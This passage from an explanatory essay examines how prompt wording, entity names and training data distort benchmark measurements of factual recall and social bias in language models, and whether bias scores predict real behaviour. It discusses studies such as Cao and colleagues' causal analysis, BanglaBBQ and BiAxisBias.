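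$$P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X = x, Z = z)\, P(Z = z)$$

where *X* is the supposed cause, *Y* the outcome and *Z* the confounder. The "do" means that somebody sets *X* to the value *x*, as if the town fixed its ice-cream sales by decree, instead of merely observing it.

### The causal graph of a prompt-based test

Cao and colleagues want to measure how the choice of model affects the test score. The causal path runs from the model, through the combination of model and prompt, to the score. But each model comes with its own training text, which is related to the test in several ways. Their graph has 11 variables and three backdoor paths:

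| Measurement bias | Backdoor path |
|---|---|
| Prompt preference | model ← training text ← language habits → prompt → model with prompt → score |
| Instance verbalisation | model ← training text ← language habits → names in the test → score |
| Sample disparity | model ← training text ← source of the training text → source of the test facts → test facts → names in the test → score |

Language habits, the usual ways of putting an idea into words, shape both the text a model is trained on and how a tester words the questions. In the third path, the arrow between the two sources can also point the other way.

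The experiments use 32 relations from LAMA, the collection of facts that Petroni and colleagues built. The models are versions of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and BART, which learns by restoring damaged text. The score is the percentage of facts for which a model ranks the right word first. Every prompt ends with the blank so that GPT-2 can fill it in.

### Prompt preference

For each relation, Cao and colleagues collected at least five prompts with the same meaning. On the relation for the languages a person speaks, BERT-large scored 3.90% with one wording and 65.44% with another, and BART-large ranged from 0.22% to 71.94%. Averaged over all relations, the results were:

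| Model | LAMA's own prompts | Worst prompts | Best prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 39.08 | 23.45 | 46.73 |
| RoBERTa-large | 32.27 | 15.64 | 41.35 |
| BART-large | 27.68 | 16.21 | 38.93 |
| GPT-2 XL | 24.19 | 11.19 | 33.52 |

The ranking of the four models changed with the prompt wording on 31 of the 32 relations (96.88%). This is a strict test of stability, since a relation presumably fails it even if only two closely matched models swap places. On the relation "owned by", four prompts produced three different winners and three different losers. GPT-2 comes last with LAMA's prompts, but GPT-2 with its best prompts beats BERT with its worst by 10 points.

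Cao and colleagues explain these differences by proposing that a model does better with wordings that resemble its training text. This is plausible, but they did not count how often each wording occurs in each model's training text, so the experiment shows that wording matters but not why.

A prompt's wording can also favour certain answers regardless of its subject. In *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024) replaced the subject of each prompt with a meaningless placeholder. For "[placeholder] is affiliated with the [blank] religion", BERT gave "Christian" about 90% probability among the possible answers. It also answered "Christian" for Albanians, where the test's correct answer is "Muslim".

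In a test of social bias, this kind of preference can hide a difference between groups. In the running example, "manager" has a probability of 0.80 after "he" and 0.30 after "she", and the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0.133. The odds of "manager" against "receptionist" are 4 to 1 for "he" and 3 to 7 for "she", so changing the pronoun changes the odds by a factor of 9.3. If another wording multiplies both odds by 20, the probabilities of "manager" become 0.988 and 0.896. The pronoun still changes the odds by a factor of 9.3, but the JSD falls to 0.022.

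Two models with equally strong stereotypes can therefore get very different scores on the same prompt if one of them predicts "manager" for everyone. A search that maximises the JSD will tend to select prompts on which the model instead spreads its probability across the stereotype words.

### Instance verbalisation

The same person or place can have several names, and the one a tester chooses can change the model's prediction. BERT-large completed "The capital of the U.S. is [blank]" with "Washington", but predicted "Chicago" when "America" replaced "the U.S." It predicted "London" as the birthplace of Isaac Newton, but "town" when the prompt called him Sir Isaac Newton.

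Cao and colleagues collected up to five names for each subject in LAMA and counted how often a model's prediction stayed the same across them. For all four models, the average was below 40%. The average can be this low even if each new name changes only a minority of the predictions. For example, if a subject has one standard name and four alternatives, and each alternative independently changes 20% of the predictions, only 0.8⁴, or 41%, stay the same across all five names. Some of the changes may be reasonable, because a bare "Einstein" could refer to someone other than Albert.

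The result of a social bias test can depend on which words represent each group. "He", "the man", "the male employee" and "James" can all represent men, but comparing "he" with "she" may give a different result from comparing "James" with "Patricia". Staab and colleagues found such a difference when they replaced explicit labels with names. The effect of the change may also vary between models.

Group words are less interchangeable than names for a country. "Boy" implies an age, and "James" suggests a language and perhaps a generation. A model that predicts "manager" less often after "the boy" than after "he" correctly reflects the age that "boy" implies. Averaging over "he", "boy" and "James" therefore removes accidental effects of wording but also changes what the test measures, from the model's predictions about a man to its predictions about a mixture of men, boys and people called James.

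Guo and colleagues' loss adds up the JSD over many pairs of group words, so it does not depend on a single pair, but it still depends on which pairs are included. If five of ten pairs are family words, such as father/mother, half of the terms in the sum are about family.

### Sample disparity

Earlier researchers concluded from LAMA that GPT-style models are worse than BERT at recalling facts, but BERT may simply have been trained on more of the relevant text. LAMA's facts come from Wikidata, a database closely related to Wikipedia. BERT's training data included Wikipedia, while GPT-2's excluded it.

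To test this, Cao and colleagues trained both models further on 99,000 sentences. They mixed Wikipedia passages that belong to LAMA with WebText, the collection of web pages used to train GPT-2, in different proportions:

| Further training | BERT-large | GPT-2 medium | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.08 | 22.60 | 16.48 |
| WebText only | 33.08 | 22.11 | 10.97 |
| 20% LAMA passages | 39.56 | 28.21 | 11.35 |
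| LAMA passages only | 42.51 | 33.12 | 9.39 |

GPT-2 medium scored 11 points higher after training on the LAMA passages than after training on WebText, and more than half of that gain appeared with only a 20% share of LAMA passages. The passages are part of the test, so many of them probably state the answers. The experiment therefore shows how much a model gains from training on the test's own material, an extreme case of training on similar text.

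The gap between the models shrank from 16.5 points to 9.4, but this is weaker evidence about Wikipedia than it seems, because training on WebText alone had already reduced the gap to 11.0, mainly because BERT lost six points. The remaining 9.4 points could come from the models' design or from their original training, which further training on 99,000 sentences cannot undo.

Whether sample disparity is an error also depends on the tester's purpose. A model trained on Wikipedia has in fact learned more of its facts. The score misleads only if the tester wants to compare the designs of BERT and GPT-2, or treats Wikipedia facts as representative of all facts. Cao and colleagues similarly ask testers to decide whether they are assessing the architecture, the training text or both.

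The same applies to social bias. A model trained mostly on Chinese text may have seen few examples of the American stereotypes in CrowS-Pairs, so it could score close to 50 even if it has learned other stereotypes that the test does not cover. A company choosing a model for American users might reasonably value that score, but a researcher would be wrong to credit it to the model's design or to a debiasing method.

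### Correcting the measurement by averaging

Cao and colleagues' correction works like the comparison of hot and cool days. They test each model with many prompts and names and give every combination the same weight for all models:

$$P(E \mid do(M = m), R = r) = \sum_{p} \sum_{x} P(p, x)\, P(E \mid m, r, p, x)$$

Here *E* is the model's performance, *m* the model, *r* the relation, *p* a prompt and *x* a fact with a particular choice of name. *P(p, x)* is the weight of each combination. Nobody can list every valid prompt and name, so Cao and colleagues draw a sample and assume all combinations are equally likely.

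They checked the correction on eight models. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked 20 relations at random and ranked the models, then counted how often the most common complete ranking appeared:

| Choice of prompts and names | Runs with the most common ranking |
|---|---|
| Drawn at random in each run | 5.5% |
| LAMA's own | 25.5% |
| Averaged over a sample | 68.5% |

The rise from 5.5% to 68.5% is the difference between choosing prompts at random in every run and averaging. Testers normally use a fixed set of prompts, so 25.5% is the more relevant starting point. Some models gained little. RoBERTa-base, for example, kept its most common rank in 77.8% of the runs after the correction, up from 75.7% with LAMA's own prompts. Any two runs also share an average of 12.5 of their 20 relations, because each run draws at random from the same 32, so rankings on entirely new relations would probably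 agree less often.

### A stable ranking can still be wrong

Agreement between runs shows that a test is consistent, but not that it measures the right thing. A test that ranked the models alphabetically would give the same ranking in every run. BERT-large kept the same rank in all 1,000 runs, both with LAMA's own prompts and after averaging, although the training experiment suggests that its score is partly due to Wikipedia. Cao and colleagues did not compare the corrected ranking with any independent measure of what the models know.

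The ranking also depends on the weights. Suppose two models get these scores with two wordings of a question:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 60 | 40 |
| Wording 2 | 30 | 45 |
| Average, equal weights | 45 | 42.5 |
| Average, wording 2 three times as common | 37.5 | 43.75 |

Model A wins if the wordings count equally, and model B wins if the second gets three times the weight. A tester can accidentally give it that weight by adding two close paraphrases of wording 2. The choice of weights can therefore decide the result, although Cao and colleagues say that they assume equal weights "without the loss of generality". For a bias test, the natural weights would be how often users write each kind of prompt, which outside researchers rarely know.

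The number of prompts matters as well. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied a different measurement, which uses a model's internal activations to detect whether it recognises a test. He paired six ways of presenting a task as a test with six ways of presenting the same task as ordinary use. Across four models of different sizes, larger models appeared to recognise tests better in 21 of the 36 combinations and worse in the other 15.

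Noël then calculated how reliably such scores can distinguish models:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{model, prompt}}}{k} + \dfrac{V_{\text{model, item}}}{n} + \dfrac{V_{\text{rest}}}{kn}}$$

*V*<sub>model</sub> is the variance due to lasting differences between the models. The next two terms measure how much the differences between models change with the prompt and with the test items. There are *k* prompts and *n* sets of items, and the last term covers all other variation. A reliability of 1 would mean that the scores reflect only lasting differences between models.

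With one prompt and one set of items, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.541, still below the conventional standard of 0.80. Noël estimates that about nine prompts would be enough to reach that standard if the models differed as much as published scores imply. These figures come from four closely related models and don't apply to bias tests, but bias researchers could do the same calculation. If their results resembled Noël's, adding more occupations to a single sentence frame would do little to improve reliability.

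Averaging does the least to correct sample disparity. The formula could account for it if *x* ranged over facts from every kind of source, but in the experiment *x* ranges over different names for the entities in LAMA's facts. A model that was trained on Wikipedia's text about Newton therefore keeps its advantage whether the test uses "Isaac Newton" or "Sir Isaac Newton".

A more direct remedy is to give every model the same preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found that one family of models may seem better than another only because it had more training on the type of task in the test. They proposed fine-tuning all the models on the same relevant data before comparing them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, did this for 61 models and 24 tests of language, knowledge and reasoning. They measured the agreement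 between rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Fine-tuning raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, this means two tests agreed on 88% of the pairs on average, up from 76%.

The choice of training data can also affect a model's test score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections in turn. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems varied by more than 16% depending on the collection.

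For social bias, giving every model the same training before the test has a more basic drawback, because the training may change the bias being measured. Fine-tuning every model on stereotyped sentences would show how readily each one learns stereotypes, but users get the model without that training. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend testing models directly to judge how they will perform as released.

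### When the search uses the model under test

Cao and colleagues fixed all their prompts before the experiments. They left out methods that optimise prompts, because these would add further unknown connections to the graph. Auto-Debias belongs to this excluded group. Its beam search scores every candidate on the model that it will debias, so the model now helps to determine the prompt:

model → prompt → model with prompt → score

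The prompt has become a mediator, a variable through which a cause has its effect, so it needs different treatment from a confounder. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, a researcher who compares only treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure will miss the benefit. Cinelli and colleagues show that adjusting for a mediator blocks part of the total effect. The correction by averaging relies on a rule that excludes mediators, so it is no longer a valid way to estimate the model's total effect on its score.

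A tester could ask the narrower question of how the models would compare on the same prompts. Averaging can answer this only if the tester runs every model on every prompt. If BERT's score comes from 500 prompts searched on BERT, and RoBERTa's from 500 searched on RoBERTa, half of the necessary results are missing, and no weighting of the two scores can replace them.

Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, collected such results for factual knowledge. They ran AutoPrompt's gradient search on one model and then used its prompts on others. The table compares BERT-base with T5-large, which reads a whole text and then writes its answer:

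| Source of the prompts | BERT-base | T5-large |
|---|---|---|
| People (LAMA's own) | 34.82 | 28.21 |
| Search on BERT-base | 50.09 | 32.32 |
| Search on T5-large | 20.83 | 42.00 |
| Search on GPT-2 medium | 18.02 | 28.90 |
| Search using both BERT-base and T5-large | 41.13 | 44.51 |

If each model uses its own searched prompts, BERT scores 50.09 and T5 scores 42.00. If both models use both sets, T5 scores higher on average, by 37.16 to 35.46. T5 also scores higher with the prompts searched on GPT-2, which by design favour neither model, but BERT scores higher with the handwritten ones. These results don't clearly show which model has learned more facts, but a tester who saw only the first comparison would have concluded that BERT had.

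In the search that used both models, BERT proposed candidate words and T5 chose among them. The resulting prompts averaged a score of 29.48 over 15 models, compared with 26.87 for prompts searched on BERT alone and 18.88 on T5 alone. But when T5 proposed the words and GPT-2 medium chose among them, the average was 15.98, lower than with either model alone.

Searched prompts can also favour frequent answers even before the subject is filled in, as when BERT answered "bishop" for everyone. To measure how much this inflates a score, Xu and colleagues removed the subject and always gave the answer that BERT found most probable. This scored 5.23% on LAMA with handwritten prompts, 13.52% with AutoPrompt's, and 16.47% with prompts made of learned vectors. On a collection in which all answers are about equally common, none of these methods exceeded 2%.

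Guo and colleagues' results for Auto-Debias avoid the problem of model-specific prompts because SEAT and CrowS-Pairs use the same sentences for every model. The problem would arise if someone used the prompt search itself as a test and ranked models by the average JSD of their 500 prompts. A higher average could mean that a model is more biased, or that the beam search worked better on it.

One alternative is to define the score as the largest JSD that any prompt of a given form can produce. This score has the same meaning for every model, even though the prompt that reaches the maximum will differ. Beam search can miss the maximum for longer prompts, but when it searches for only one word, it tries every candidate and finds the exact maximum. Testers could compare these one-word scores across models if they used the same word lists, but the scores would describe only the worst case among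 very short prompts.

Comparing a model before and after debiasing raises the same difficulty, because the search chose the prompts to suit the original model. Any further training may disturb the quirks that made its JSD so high on them, even if its stereotypes stay as strong as before. The remedy is again to test both versions on both sets of prompts, including those from a new search on the debiased model. Suppose the results were as follows (the figures are invented):

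| Source of the prompts | JSD, original model | JSD, debiased model |
|---|---|---|
| Search on the original model | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Search on the debiased model | 0.05 | 0.28 |

The second row shows that the training mostly moved the difference between the groups to other prompts. The first row alone would suggest that debiasing had removed most of it. If the debiased model had scored only 0.06 in the second row, the search would have failed to find a comparable difference anywhere, which would be much better evidence that debiasing had worked.

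## How bias scores change with the wording, and whether they predict behaviour

Cao and colleagues used causal analysis to explain why a prompt's wording can distort a test, but their experiments tested factual knowledge. When other researchers reworded tests of social bias, the scores often changed a lot.

### Rewording the early tests

In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) tested RoBERTa with sentence templates from earlier bias studies, which they reworded while keeping the essential meaning. For instance, they changed the tense or replaced a word with a synonym. A small group of language-processing experts voted on which rewordings to keep.

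One template, "[group word] is [trait]", came from Kurita and colleagues. Seshadri and colleagues used the same log probability bias score and counted how many traits it linked more strongly with men:

| Verb in the template | Positive traits | Negative traits |
|---|---|---|
| is | 21.74% | 21.10% |
| was | 66.52% | 70.96% |
| can be described as | 6.09% | 2.74% |

Changing the verb from "is" to "was" would change a tester's conclusion from RoBERTa linking most traits with women to linking most with men. In every row, however, positive and negative traits have similar percentages, as in Kurita and colleagues' own results, so the verb mainly shifts a general lean towards one gender that the correction for priors does not remove. The difference between the columns, which would show whether RoBERTa attributes better traits to men, is less than five percentage points with each of the three verbs.

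In a second experiment, Seshadri and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise sentiment and gave it sentences like "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]". For 13 of 40 rewordings, the conclusion about gender bias differed from the one reached with the original wording. Twelve of these 13 changes were only between "more positive about men" and "no significant difference", and a small change in the score near the significance threshold is enough to cause that. Across all 40 rewordings, the model was more positive about men in 28, showed no significant difference in 11 and was more positive about women in one.

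*The Tail Wagging the Dog* (Selvam, Dev and colleagues, 2022) made similar changes to two benchmarks. In one, a model must decide whether "The doctor bought a bagel" implies or contradicts "The man bought a bagel", and the right answer is neither. Negating the verb in both sentences cut one older model's measured bias from 41.64 to 13.40, and that model switched places with a version of RoBERTa in the ranking. The other benchmark, Winogender, counts how often a model links a pronoun to a different person when "he" becomes "she". A system built on SpanBERT looked less biased than the small version of UnifiedQA on the original sentences, but more biased when an adjective preceded the occupation, as in "the cruel engineer".

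Selvam and colleagues argue that such benchmarks assume models understand language almost perfectly. If a model tends to link "she" with the nearest noun, Winogender counts that as a stereotype about occupations. Scores also depend on which occupations are included. When they drew 100 random samples, each with a tenth of the first benchmark's occupations, the scores of three models overlapped so much that the models' ranking often changed.

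Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022), in *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, replaced templates with sentences from Wikipedia. They shortened each sentence so that a pronoun could come next, as in "A silversmith is a person who crafts objects from silver where". For comparison, they used 17 templates such as "The silversmith said that". The figures below are the average gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word:

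| Version of GPT-2 | Wikipedia sentences | Templates | Templates with "person" instead of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 0.051 | 0.173 | 0.120 |
| Small | 0.060 | 0.164 | 0.126 |
| Medium | 0.042 | 0.142 | 0.080 |
| Large | 0.038 | 0.175 | 0.131 |

In the last column, between 56% and 77% of the template gap remains when the sentence names no job, so most of the gap reflects GPT-2's general tendency to write "he" in such sentences. In the Wikipedia sentences, replacing the job title with "person" left the gap unchanged in the medium model and increased it in the large one, so these sentences don't isolate the effect of the job either. However, they still describe the work, so the model could infer the job from the rest of the text.

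The choice of measure also makes some templates look more different than they are. The gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" was 0.006 after "The [job] wanted that" and 0.266, more than 40 times as large, after "The [job] drove because". But "he" was 2.0 times as probable as "she" in the first template and 4.0 times as probable in the second. The gap is small in the first template because a pronoun rarely follows "wanted that", so both probabilities are small. The average ratio favoured "he" in all 17 templates.

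### Separating wording from chance

A chat model can give different answers to the same question, even at temperature zero, where it should always choose the most probable word. So when an answer changes after a rewording, the rewording may not be the cause. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) measured how much answers changed with rewording and with repetition in eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers asked each model whether it agreed with 200 stereotyped statements, wording the question in five equivalent ways.

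Of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement, 17.1% produced a different answer to at least one of the five questions. Five questions offer more opportunities for a change than two or three, so Gan and colleagues also ran a matched comparison on 320 combinations. On average, 10.5% of the answers changed across three different wordings, compared with 6.3% across three identical calls, a difference of 4.25 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 7.47). Wording had a real effect, but repeating the same question produced about 60% as many changes as rewording it. A study that compares wordings without repeating any calls will therefore count some of this noise as an effect of wording.

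Each model's overall score also varied with the wording of the question, by 5.0 points for the model that varied least and 14.0 for the one that varied most. The ranking of the models changed less. Four of the five wordings put them in nearly the same order as the average of all five, while the other reversed 4 of the 28 pairs. GPT-OSS 20B had the lowest score with every wording, and most of the changes in rank were in the middle.

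Changing the task had a larger effect than changing the question. Gan and colleagues presented the same 200 statements in four formats, three of which imitated BBQ, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. In nine of the 28 pairs of models, which model was more biased depended on the format. In five of these pairs, one model was clearly more biased in one format and clearly less biased in another, so near-ties do not explain these reversals.

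They then asked how a tester should spend a fixed budget of 200 responses per model. Their reference was each model's average score over 360 templates, which cover 18 conditions such as different tasks, assigned roles and tones:

| Conditions covered | Average error in the score | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single template) | 10.63 points | 20.6% |
| 4 | 6.28 points | 12.1% |
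| 9 | 3.80 points | 8.1% |
| 18 | 1.85 points | 5.7% |

The direction of this result is unsurprising, because a broader sample was bound to come closer to an average over the same templates. The size of the improvement is still useful to know, because it required no extra responses. Drawing 200 combinations of template and statement at random worked about as well as careful planning, with an error of 1.86 points. Noël reached a similar conclusion for a different kind of test, calculating that more test items could not make up for having only one prompt.

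Bias scores also depend on which part of the answer testers score, and they are much higher for choices than for explanations. In another experiment, Gan and colleagues required each model to choose an answer and explain it, and three language models judged the explanations. In 31.2% of 7,959 responses, the choice matched the stereotype but the explanation did not endorse it. The reverse happened in 3.0%. A question that offers only two people to choose from can force a model to pick one, even if it then explains that neither choice has any basis.

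### One benchmark in three wordings

Gomes, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaBBQ*, adapted the multiple-choice test BBQ to Bangladesh, in English and Bangla. A question might describe two job applicants, one of whom went to a madrasa, and ask which of them is less competent. If the text gives no evidence, the right answer is "unknown". The bias score for these questions is

$$s = (1 - a)(2b - 1)$$

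where *a* is the share of correct "unknown" answers and *b* is the share of stereotyped answers among those that name a person. A model that always answers "unknown" scores 0, as does one that picks either person equally often. The score is 1 if the model always names the person who fits the stereotype.

Gomes and colleagues tried three wordings of the instructions on 372 sets of questions that Bangladeshi annotators had approved:

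| Model and language | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, English | 0.475 | 0.315 | 0.264 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Bangla | 0.402 | 0.141 | 0.311 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, English | 0.148 | 0.094 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Bangla | 0.219 | 0.140 | 0.106 |
| Qwen3-8B, English | 0.290 | 0.260 | run failed |
| Qwen3-8B, Bangla | 0.211 | 0.200 | 0.132 |

Every score is positive, so all three models lean towards the stereotype whatever the wording, but the wording changes how strongly they lean. GPT-4.1-mini's highest score is 1.8 times its lowest in English and almost three times its lowest in Bangla.

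The wording may change the score by changing how often the model answers "unknown", even if the share of its other answers that follow the stereotype stays the same. With the first wording, GPT-4.1-mini correctly answered "unknown" to 36.8% of the English questions. By the formula, a score of 0.475 then means that about 88% of its other answers followed the stereotype. If that percentage stayed the same and the "unknown" answers rose to 65%, the score would drop to about 0.26. One of the added wordings includes an instruction to answer "based only on the context above", which may well encourage caution.

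GPT-4.1-mini scored higher than Gemini in all six comparisons, although by only 0.001 in one of them. In Bangla, Qwen3-8B went from the least biased of the three models with the first wording to the most biased with the second. However, Gomes and colleagues ran most of Qwen3-8B's later tests through a different online service, so the wording may not be the only cause. Comparisons between languages can reverse too. GPT-4.1-mini was more biased in English with the first two wordings but more biased in Bangla with the third.

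### Prompts that look like a test of bias

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, examined whether results change when a prompt reveals that it is testing for gender bias. They gave six open models descriptions of a person's appearance, such as a moustache or long hair, and recorded the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". Each prompt came in up to four versions, with or without a mention of gender and with or without an instruction. The plainest version of one prompt began "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear", followed by the description. Another version replaced "word" with "gendered pronoun", and two more turned the sentence into a question.

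To compare two versions, they added up the changes in the three pronouns' shares and halved the sum:

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_{g} \left| p_1(g) - p_2(g) \right|$$

Suppose "he", "she" and "they" have shares of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 with one version and 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45 with the other. "He" loses 0.40, while "she" gains 0.05 and "they" gains 0.35, so 40% of the probability has moved and the result is 0.40. The average was about 0.5 for most of the models. Mentioning gender had a larger effect than adding an instruction, except in Llama 3.1 8B, where it had hardly any effect.

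With more test-like prompts, all six models moved away from "he" and towards "they", while the change for "she" varied. Gao and Kreiss also rewrote the prompts of two published benchmarks to make gender more prominent, and the measured bias sometimes reversed direction.

One explanation is that the training data contain many bias tests and discussions of fairness, so the models have learned which answers usually appear there. Gao and Kreiss stress that this would not require a model to be aware of a test. A simpler explanation for part of the effect is that asking for a gendered pronoun differs from asking for any word. Either way, a benchmark with explicit questions about gender may underestimate how often a model writes "he" in ordinary text.

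They also found larger shifts when they counted the pronouns a model wrote than when they compared probabilities. For example, if the probability of "he" falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and "they" has the rest, the probabilities barely change, but a model that always writes the most probable word switches from always writing "he" to always writing "they".

Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, concealed the group label instead. They gave 14 models everyday moral dilemmas and asked what to do if a particular person was affected. The prompt either stated that person's gender and race or contained a logic puzzle from which the model had to work them out. They compared each model's decisions with those it made without any information about the person's identity.

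When the puzzle replaced the label, decisions that turned against the person became 4.4 percentage points more common, while those that turned in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points. The models almost always solved the puzzles, so mistaken identities do not explain the shift, but the effort of solving the puzzles might. In a control experiment, the puzzle concerned favourite numbers and letters, and first names conveyed gender and race. This version produced between 85% and 100% of the original shift in three smaller models, but only 19% in DeepSeek V3.2 and 33% in Gemini 3 Flash, so the hidden label itself seems to matter more in those two.

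Shafiei and colleagues then checked whether the imbalance depended on how they phrased the question about the affected person. They tried three new phrasings on six models and 20 dilemmas. In 16 of the 18 combinations of model and phrasing, decisions still turned against the person more often than in their favour. This held for four of the six models with every new phrasing, which is good evidence that the direction of a finding can stay the same when the question is reworded.

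The size varied much more. For Gemma 2 9B, the difference between favourable and unfavourable changes was −29.7, +13.4 and −5.3 points with the three phrasings. The 13.4-point difference is three times the main effect reported by Shafiei and colleagues, although they describe the two exceptions as small. The check also covers only part of the original finding, because it compares the two rates with each other, whereas the main result concerns how much each rate rises without the label.

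### Direction, size and ranking

The direction of bias is the most robust of the three conclusions a tester might draw. GPT-2 leaned towards "he" on average in all 17 templates, and every BanglaBBQ score was positive. The clearest reversal was in RoBERTa's links between traits and gender, where the measure counts how many traits lie on the male side of zero. If many traits lie close to zero, a slight shift in all of them can turn a minority into a majority. Reporting the average score alongside the count would show whether this had happened.

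A bias score can lean the same way across templates for reasons other than a job stereotype. GPT-2 preferred "he" after every template partly because it also prefers "he" after "The person said that". Finding a male lean in all 17 rewordings of a template is therefore good evidence of a general preference for "he", but weaker evidence of a stereotype about any particular job.

The size of a bias score rarely stays the same when the prompt is reworded. A statement such as "GPT-4.1-mini has a bias of 0.475" is therefore incomplete without the prompt, and the same model could pass or fail a fixed limit of, say, 0.3 depending on the instructions. A debiasing result from one set of sentences also needs to be checked on reworded ones. BERT's CrowS-Pairs score for gender moved by 2.7 points after Auto-Debias, while model scores in *BiAxisBias* moved by 5 to 14 points when only the question changed,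 although the two scales differ and the numbers are not directly comparable.

Models with very different bias scores usually keep their order when the wording changes, but models with similar scores often swap places. Changing the task can reverse even clear differences. If several wordings give the same order, it is therefore reasonable to say that one model is more biased than another on that kind of question, but calling a model "the least biased" requires evidence from several tasks.

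### Agreement between tests and behaviour

A bias score may not predict how a model behaves in use, even if it stays the same under every wording. Researchers distinguish intrinsic measures, which examine a model's internal vectors or word probabilities, from extrinsic measures, which examine its performance on a task. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) compares the two using static word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word a single vector regardless of context. Its intrinsic measure is WEAT, the word-association test that SEAT extends to sentences.

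They made the embeddings more or less biased, either by removing some of the stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors closer together or further apart. After each change, they ran WEAT again, trained a system on the embeddings and measured that system's bias. The systems either worked out whom a pronoun refers to, in English, or detected hate speech, in English or Spanish. Across hundreds of systems, they found a moderately high correlation between WEAT scores and the systems' bias in a few conditions, and no correlation or a negative one in most.

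Mismatched words may explain part of this. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the extrinsic tests, so that both measures covered the same bias. The correlations were then moderate to high for the pronoun test, but there was still little or no correlation for hate speech. The paper still warns against substituting WEAT for the pronoun test, because WEAT could underestimate the bias.

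*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) describes a similar dependence on data. An earlier study had found that an intrinsic measure correlated strongly with several extrinsic ones when researchers computed both on the same dataset. With a different dataset for the intrinsic measure, the squared correlation was 0.025, which means that one measure accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in the other.

Intrinsic measures also give conflicting results. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) compared measures for pretrained language models. According to Seshadri and colleagues, it found that changing the template or the method of extracting vectors often led to very different conclusions. SEAT scores similarly depend on the choice of sentence vector.

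Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) make the closest comparison with everyday use in *Bias in Language Models*. They adapted three short tests of gender and occupation from the literature, which they call "trick tests", and designed three matching measurements for longer texts. They then had seven chat models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for people learning English. Results on the short tests did not correspond to results on the longer texts. With only seven models, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, it provides no evidence that a short test would help someone choose a model for writing children's stories.

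### What the strong correlations compare

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They reported correlations of at least 0.94 between the gender bias built into a model and its bias when it follows a prompt. They measured both with WinoBias sentences, which mention two workers and a pronoun. For the built-in bias, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the two occupations as a continuation. For the prompted bias, they had the model answer a multiple-choice question, with or without worked examples.

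An occupation's score is how often the model chose it when the pronoun was male minus how often it chose it when the pronoun was female. If a model chooses the carpenter in 80% of sentences with "he" and 30% of those with "she", the carpenter's score is 50 points. The correlation compares one model's scores for 40 occupations before and after prompting. A high correlation means that the jobs the model associates most with male pronouns before prompting are also the ones it associates most with them afterwards.

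Such a correlation ignores the overall amount of bias. If three occupations score 60, 20 and −40 before prompting and 30, 10 and −20 afterwards, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the bias has halved. Nor does it reveal whether the more biased of two models will remain so. The averages that Sivakumar and colleagues report for four models show both effects:

| Model | Average bias before prompting | Average bias with worked examples |
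|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.87 | 25.72 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.06 | 29.15 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.46 | 27.07 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.96 | 11.18 |

Llama 3 8B was the most biased of the four before prompting and the second least biased with worked examples. (The figures for prompts without examples are less useful, because the published rows for Llama 3 8B and Mistral are identical in all eight columns, presumably through a copying mistake.)

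The study by Sivakumar and colleagues is compatible with those that found weak agreement because they asked different questions. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues asked whether changing an intrinsic score changes a later system, and Lum and colleagues asked whether a test identifies the models that behave worse. Sivakumar and colleagues asked whether one model keeps the same pattern of stereotypes on the same sentences. Most of the debiasing prompts they tried left the pattern almost intact, which matters for developers who hope that instructions will remove a stereotype. An exception was a prompt that stated the reverse stereotype (all people in one occupation are men, all in the other are women), which turned the correlation for Llama 3 8B negative, at −0.62.

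The pattern was less stable for some other groups. On BBQ questions, the lowest correlations were 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation, compared with 0.98 for age. Sivakumar and colleagues recommend reducing bias in the pretrained model so that it does not carry over. They make no claim about causes and did not test whether debiasing a pretrained model improves its prompted answers, though their correlations make this plausible.

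### Training a model on its own test

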